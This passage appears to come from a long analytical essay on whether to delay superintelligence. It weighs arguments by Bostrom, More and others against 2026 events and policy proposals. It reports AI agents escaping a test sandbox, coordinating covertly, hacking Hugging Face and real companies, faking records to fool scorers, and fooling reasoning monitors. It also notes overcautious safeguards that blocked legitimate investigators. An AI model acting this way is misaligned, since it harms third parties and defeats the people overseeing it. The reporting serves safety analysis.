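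This doesn't make the calculations wrong, but it is a good reason to repeat the main assumption wherever the paper states a conclusion, especially since a company could easily quote "swift to harbor" and omit "slow to berth".

#### Delay as postponement

A ten-year delay would do far less harm than a permanent ban, which would deny everyone the benefits of superintelligence. About 620 million people, nearly 8 percent of everyone now alive, would die during the ten years, but the other 92 percent could still have all those benefits later.

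Medicine would also keep improving during the delay. One commenter argued that AI could bring ambitious benefits without the autonomy and generality usually associated with superintelligence. If narrow AI and ordinary research prevented a quarter of the deaths in that period, about 465 million people would die instead of 620 million.

In an even more hopeful example from Bostrom's paper, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for superintelligence at a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries now. A commenter complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety work in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom gave no figure in his replies. He said progress in longevity medicine had been slow, but that AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrived, which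 would be another reason to pause late.

Another commenter turned Bostrom's reasoning into an argument for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. In the simplest model, even a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 more years adds 42 years to life expectancy, and if the procedure fails, nobody else dies. Bostrom thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough. But hardly anyone signs up, and he considered the social obstacles formidable.

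Even with these alternatives, people who die during the delay would get none of the benefits of superintelligence. For a woman of 85 who does not want to be frozen after death, a ten-year postponement may be no better than a permanent ban. Waiting also exposes people alive today to other disasters. Bostrom mentions a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that would kill many of them, even though humanity would recover. He wrote that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace.

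The delay also has to end. In the model it does, as long as safety work continues, because the risk falls towards a fixed launch threshold. This answers one commenter's worry that the model would produce another three-year delay each time it was run. Like Bostrom's swimmer, a government might still keep postponing the date.

#### What people want besides long lives

Kulveit observed that people also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. This reply is compatible with the person-affecting view, since these are the wishes of people who already exist.

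Bostrom answered each point. He repeated that love for one's parents offsets love for one's children. He argued that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better, and that most people already use devices they don't understand. The wish for the world not to end, he said, belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had "lamely" set aside.

His answer about families is incomplete. Many people hope for grandchildren who have not been born yet, and there are no unborn older relatives to offset them. He concedes the point about the world's survival. The model leaves out the preference of anyone alive today who would give up several years of life so that humanity could continue.

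Other commenters doubted that most people want to live for centuries. Many religious and conservative people see the pursuit of immortality as hubris, and some would find the change almost as unwelcome as human extinction. For someone who places no value on longer life or on the other benefits, the break-even risk is zero. Häggström likewise expects that the average person would think you had lost your mind if you asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. This is only a guess, since he cites no survey, but Bostrom doesn't cite one on that question either.

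#### Consent

Häggström says he insisted on informed consent in his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, though consent from a solid majority of humanity would be enough for him. Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and Häggström thinks the omission suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". The physicist Max Tegmark took a similar position in a debate hosted by Shapira, where he favoured a ban on superintelligence until there is a consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it.

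Bostrom had partly answered this objection in his reply to Kulveit. He said that the patient in the surgery analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the options can help. He treated who ought to decide as a separate question. He also thought the real decision would probably be made through a process that was neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the useful question was how various people might influence it.

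This is a reasonable defence of publishing the analysis, but it does not justify a launch without consent, and he did not claim that it did. The surgery analogy supports Häggström, because a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient acts wrongly even if the operation is likely to succeed.

Supporters of an early launch can reply that people dying of cancer never consented to a delay. The commenters argued about whether delay harms these people or only fails to help them. One said that slowing medical progress only fails to help them, as when a scientist retires early and never finds a cure. Another compared a government that stops AI companies to a gunman who prevents a surgeon from operating. The gunman is closer to a legal ban, because a ban uses force. But this surgeon's operation might kill everyone in the city, and people may normally use force against someone who puts them in that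 kind of danger. How large the danger must be to justify force is disputed, so the argument from consent still depends partly on the risk.

#### Future people

Habryka made the most far-reaching objection. He compared Bostrom's approach to advising someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others, and called that attitude "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also imagined a world in which everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, but under Bostrom's approach nobody would lose anything.

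The charge of sociopathy is unfair, because the model gives every living person's life the same weight. The infertility example is much harder to answer. Bostrom said he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it might be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision. He also argued that governments act more as if they served current citizens than everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on the present population's comfort, and they leave their debts to later generations.

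Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. This is evidence that most people do not put the distant future first, but they may still care about it, and a little concern is enough to change Bostrom's results considerably.

One commenter tested this by rerunning the basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from about 19 to 6 percent, and people could still expect to live about 1,008 more years. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

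The size of the sacrifice is an assumption, and the calculation does not show how much future generations gain from it. Bostrom says his own impersonal analysis "might never get done".

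## 2026: Benefits, failures and safety progress in recent systems

Some of the dispute is about facts, and new evidence emerged in 2026 on several of the factual questions, including how close the medical benefits are, whether people can recover from AI's failures, and how quickly safety work advances.

### Scientific results and lives saved

More's argument against delay depends on benefits reaching people alive now. The year's most promising biological result is disputed. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced an early finding from the company's new biology laboratory. Its scientists had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to search a huge DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that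 950 agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, spent 21 hours on the search. They picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the microbial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. But nobody knows yet what the enzymes do, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his own unpublished work contained "essentially the same finding". According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he also said his team had been sharing its research with Claude. So it is unclear how much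 the agents discovered independently. Even if Mestre is right, it would be useful to finish in a day a search that Anthropic estimates would take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

Such a finding can take decades to lead to a treatment. Biologists first described CRISPR's repeats in 1987, and regulators approved the first CRISPR-based medicine in 2023.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science.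 The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error.

At the end of November, Infobae reported that about 42 percent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, in the proofs that nobody has formalised. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which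 would show how selective the release was.

Some of the proofs may be correct but of little use. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Other mathematicians were enthusiastic, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics.

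The manuscripts are good evidence that AI can do original intellectual work, but mathematics suits it unusually well because a computer can check a proof without putting anyone at risk, and much faster than any trial could test an anti-ageing drug. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours to produce a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

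In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a 12-week trial, with 71 patients, of rentosertib, a drug it had developed with AI for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to find out whether the drug helps people live longer. Showing that a treatment slows ageing would take even longer. Researchers would have to follow people for years or rely on markers, such as blood tests, that may not predict how long someone lives.

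These results are stronger evidence for More's claim that AI can speed up research than for any claim that it has already saved lives. Better medical results would not settle the argument in his favor, because if systems like today's can find the medicines, fewer people would die as a result of delaying superintelligence.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

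OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Instead, they turned an internal store of software packages into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used the board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. (Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report but did not pay them.)

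The agents were trying to pass a test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. But according to their written reasoning, they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. The attack was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

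Hugging Face lost some credentials and internal data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to concern the tests. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and could read 956 secrets stored there.

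Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, although the company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in and about ten weeks after an agent left the first note for others. An OpenAI team had seen some of this behaviour in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop.

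Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, which fits More's view that good defences depend on advanced technology. But the leading commercial models were no help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the company had to use a model it could run on its own computers. More would recognise those safeguards as a precaution that did harm.

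The incident gives less support to the view that AIs will keep one another in check. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90 percent quickly took part, although they often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was unethical. All of them ran on just two OpenAI models, so the incident is weak evidence about whether AIs with different makers and training would have colluded.

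### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs, and a later assessment by Anthropic adds a fourth. In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open.

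- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data, and deleted records. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get into a database.
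- An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic took much longer than OpenAI to detect its incidents. The fourth happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially managed to contact had noticed nothing. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the earlier cases, which had gone undetected for up to three months.

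In its later assessment, Anthropic also withdrew its earlier view of the cause. On 30 July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models' written reasoning treated the real internet as part of the exercise. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. Even the research model that stopped may have done so by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the replays.

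Properly sealing off the tests would have prevented these four incidents, but it would not remove the underlying problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that in August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a different test, where the institute had given it internet access on purpose.

### Did trial and error work?

Someone who agrees with More can point out that nearly everything trial and error requires was in place. The damage was limited, the victims survived, and the companies published what had gone wrong. OpenAI also learned things that thought experiments alone could not have taught it. It found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and that agents rarely gave up on tasks they could not do, and it began training models to stop safely and report a broken task. It also found that its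 models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products.

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky can answer that the containment failed, and that people got a second attempt only because these systems were weak and had narrow aims. The OpenAI agents tried to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found small faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, but in every case they saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not human investigators. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own incidents. A system trying to stay hidden would have had weeks at OpenAI, or months at Anthropic, before anyone looked.

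Both readings fit the facts. The incidents show that people can recover from failures by systems like these, but not that they will recover from failures by systems that can erase evidence of their actions and resist a shutdown. Bostrom's argument about trial and error was always about the second kind of failure.

The incidents bear on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. Anthropic says it had seen milder versions of both faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, in earlier models. This supports More's view, since small failures did come before the larger ones. But Anthropic had described those small failures publicly and still did not prevent the larger ones, and its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. OpenAI already had tools for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. Learning by trial and error also requires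 people to act on the first error, and here they mostly did not act until an error made the news.

### Safety research with real systems to study

Bostrom's advice to build human-level AI quickly and then pause depends on safety work speeding up once researchers have the real system to study. An experiment Anthropic published in August gives this some support. Claude worked without human help on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy. For each one, it searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a smaller model and tested the result. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, a method that raises a score from 40 to 88 out of 100 closes 48 of the missing 60 points, or 80 percent of the gap.

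Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. Its methods also worked on tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception it averaged 85 percent, while six experienced researchers averaged 20. The comparison favors Claude because it could make more than 150 attempts in a single run, while the 28 people in the whole study had up to eight hours each and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. When Anthropic compared only the best method from each side on deception, Claude's did 20 percent better.

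A second test came closer to Bostrom's scenario. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which went through the company's full procedure, closed 72 percent. The weaker system had therefore done much of the alignment work on the stronger one.

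But nobody can convert these percentages into a reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The benchmarks cover failures that researchers already know how to measure, while the incidents occurred in a situation Anthropic had never tested, a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real. The study also did not test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. The automated researchers sometimes cheated, too. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 percent, but it could miss attempts the model did not mention in its reasoning.

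Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event would have caught its incidents. They missed the worst one because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's persuasive argument that its surroundings were simulated. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch this behaviour. OpenAI reports better results from reading its models' reasoning. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it had improved them with the benefit of hindsight. Anthropic expects both monitoring and the prevention of cheating to get harder as models advance.

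One test directly measures progress between models, using a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, a large improvement in a few months. The test supports Bostrom's view that researchers learn things from real systems that they could not learn beforehand, since Anthropic could design it only after the incident. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test does not show how they would behave on the real internet. A 30 percent failure rate would also be far too high for a system that could do irreversible damage.

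### What experts estimate

The incidents and benchmarks don't yield a probability of catastrophe, so people often turn to surveys. In October 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conference proceedings. They asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 16 percent. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome this bad at 10 percent or more.

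In one version of the question, which covered only cases where the same outcome resulted from human inability to control advanced AI, the median estimate was 10 percent. The two estimates are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. The difference matters in Bostrom's basic model. With today's death rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year, people should launch at once if the risk is 5 percent, but wait about four and a half years if it is 10 percent.

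The survey figures don't belong in that formula anyway, because the formula uses the risk of launching a particular system today. The researchers were estimating the risk from all future AI, after whatever safety work and regulation they expected, and some of them may have given low figures because they thought people would be careful. About 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and they answered almost three years before the incidents of 2026.

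Experience in forecasting does not produce agreement either. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. The participants discussed their reasons for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but the two groups ended about as far apart as they began.

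The companies also publish their own assessments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report covered the period up to 15 July, about a week before the company started looking for its breaches. Ratings in words are hard to use in calculations because one reader may take "low" to mean one in a hundred while another takes it to mean one in a million.

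## 2025–2026: What each view asks of governments and companies

People who disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 90 percent still have to decide whether a company may launch its next system and who bears the burden of proof. Governments can require approval before a launch or make companies pay for harm afterwards. They can also impose a long pause, a short one or none. And they have to divide limited money among making AI more capable, making it safer and preparing to recover from accidents.

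### Four positions

| Choice | More | Bostrom | Wood | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their case? | Those who want restrictions | No fixed rule; compare the risk of launching with the deaths from waiting | Stricter standards where failure could mean global ruin | Anyone who wants to build superintelligence |
| Approval or liability? | Liability and insurance, with no central agency | No recommendation | Strict safeguards against ruin, trial and error for local harm | A ban under an international treaty |
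| How long a pause? | No general pause | Usually a short one, after human-level AI exists and before full deployment | As long as it takes to find a safe way forward | A worldwide halt with no end date |
| What deserves more effort? | Beneficial technology and defences | Safety work, above all on the finished system | Research on how AI failures could become ruinous | Enforcing the ban and making people more intelligent |

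Bostrom does not recommend a policy, so the column for him shows what usually comes out best in his model. He thinks rules that allow human-level AI once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria would be hard to write precisely enough.

All four positions allow for superintelligence eventually, and all depend on evidence that AI companies now mostly hold. More requires regulators to prove that a system is dangerous, which they can hardly do without knowing how it behaved in tests. Bostrom's pause depends on test results, Wood's research requires knowing how systems fail, and the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want relies on inspections. Independent evaluators inside the companies would therefore be useful under all four positions, though More might object if they worked for a central agency.

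The views diverge when evaluators report that they can't tell whether a system is safe. More would then allow the launch under his burden of proof, while Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid it. Bostrom's answer would depend on how much safer another year of work would probably make the system. Unlike Fuller, none of the four gives priority to recovery.

### Opportunity becomes official policy

In January 2025 the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which made 50 recommendations for expanding computing capacity and spreading AI through the economy and public services. In February US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. The US government's AI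 Action Plan, published in July, described AI as a race that America had to win and called for fewer rules, faster construction of data centres and exports of American technology to allies.

These governments were mainly interested in economic growth and national power, so they meant something slightly different by opportunity than More does. A country could gain a great deal of both without anyone escaping ageing. A cure for cancer also helps patients whichever country discovers it. Winning the race matters more if one expects an authoritarian government to write the rules for the loser, but that is a different argument from the one about lives lost to delay.

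Governments continued to work on the dangers. The American plan called for research on interpretability and control, and for testing whether frontier models (the most capable at any time) threatened national security. The British institute kept testing such models under its new name.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI.

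The statement puts the burden of proof on developers but specifies how they could meet it, so it falls short of a permanent ban. However, it sets no numerical threshold for "safely". If most researchers came to believe that superintelligence carried a 5 percent risk of extinction, Bostrom's basic model would usually recommend an immediate launch, while many signatories would surely say that the condition had not been met.

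### The companies ask for a slower pace

Early in 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Around the same time, Häggström criticised an essay by Amodei that ended with the words "We have no time to lose." In it, Amodei discussed the dangers of AI at length but insisted on pushing ahead.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, so he knows how delay can hurt a family. But he had become convinced that safety work could not keep up. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those but more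 capable might take over much of the internet.

He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were far too weak to show researchers how a dangerous model would behave. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The plan did not call for a halt to training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime, since laws take time.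 He also wanted tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so that it could not use the slowdown to overtake the United States. An open letter from employees of AI companies had also called for pacing AI development.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the proposal, but the US and Chinese governments, whose cooperation mattered most, did not. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Companies were now asking for restraint and governments were refusing it, which reverses the usual picture of regulators holding back innovators.

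In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. At the end of the month, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei later said the accord called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

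#### A race to the top?

Amodei's case for building dangerous technology carefully depends on what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

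In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad bargain. Anthropic's rivals copy its safety practices, but they also try to match its capabilities, and he thinks even its best practices are nowhere near good enough for superintelligence. Both effects are real. OpenAI quickly matched the promise to admit outside evaluators, but rivals can copy such a promise much more easily than they can give up a lead. Bostrom and colleagues had warned that developers in a race may avoid any safety method that takes time to install, uses a lot of computing power or makes the system perform worse.

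### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both went further. Amodei's second essay outlined a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or begin using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test frontier models, and the government can block a release or internal use that presents an unacceptable risk.
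3. Independent evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. Companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The government paces the frontier itself, for instance by holding back models that pass certain thresholds until safety and security have improved to match.

Max More would object most to the second and fifth elements, which would create something like the "Department of AI" he opposed. Amodei tries to limit arbitrary or secret decisions by requiring a well-defined administrative process. But Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that disputed judgement calls are probably unavoidable, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. He would give the government this power anyway, since he trusts companies even less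 to weigh the public's interests against their own.

More had wanted to rely on liability. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that neither liability nor regulation is enough without the other. On this view, companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and obeying the new law should not protect them from lawsuits. The law can require precautions that are not yet standard in the industry, which courts might not do. Lawsuits can deal with harms that legislators failed to anticipate, but the worst case would still be left to the regulator.

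Amodei also wants a federal law to set minimum requirements that states could usually exceed. Some binding rules already existed. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Both laws rely heavily on the companies' own assessments, and neither sets a general limit on the pace of AI development.

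#### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, company president Greg Brockman and colleagues, says that human empowerment is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company's argument that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

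This resembles More's old hope that people would become superintelligent along with their machines, but More expected this to happen naturally, whereas OpenAI would hold the machines back until people caught up. It also rules out the succession that Goertzel and Faggella would welcome. Some people at the leading companies may be closer to their view. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions a report that some Anthropic employees had come to expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the report and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

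OpenAI would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they went past each of a series of capability thresholds. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Amodei's regulator would seem to need grounds for calling a risk unacceptable before blocking a release. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the successive words of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ before seeing them, its perplexity is

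(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that predicted the text perfectly would have a perplexity of 1. The measure is attractive because developers can calculate it exactly and it tends to improve as models become more capable. But a company could train a model to be much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would therefore also use other tests, and wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

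OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future. Never building it might itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. The company did not say how long it would wait for a safe way to build it before giving up.

### How much time do these measures buy?

Anthropic immediately adopted two small measures. It postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January at the earliest. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

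According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to working on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January. But smaller research projects continue in the meantime and will recover some of the lost time.

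Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate how far such measures would postpone two milestones. One is the full automation of AI research, and the other is a system that can do nearly all white-collar work. These are its median estimates, with a wide range of uncertainty:

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
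| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The estimates for the longer period generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. In the forecasting model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks has a much smaller effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

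If a 14-day rule postponed a successful superintelligence by two weeks, about 2.4 million people would die in that time, at 170,000 a day. Someone who counts only people now alive should still accept the delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that two weeks of work would achieve it.

Critics on the precautionary side found the measures almost worthless. In September Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50 when he ought to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He supposes that once AI starts improving itself, six more generations of models might be enough to reach the critical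 level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days.

Lifland is less dismissive, since even a short wait gives a company practice in doing without its newest model. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without falling behind.

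Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it takes to make AI safe. If it takes a year or two, a country with a modest lead can wait on its own, but if it takes ten years, even the most cautious American law would fail unless other countries joined in.

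#### Do the companies have another motive?

Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers suggests the less flattering explanation that frontier companies want rules to protect them from competitors. This is easy to suspect because Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock market flotation on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's essay. A licensing system with compulsory audits would probably burden a small company more than a rich one.

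Self-interest explains some of the proposals better than others. A company gains little protection from delaying its own model, staying open to lawsuits or letting states pass stricter laws. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI wanted common standards so that companies that spent more time on safety would not fall behind faster rivals. Such standards would serve OpenAI's interests, but a company that sincerely wanted to be careful would also ask for them.

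### Is this the pause Bostrom recommends?

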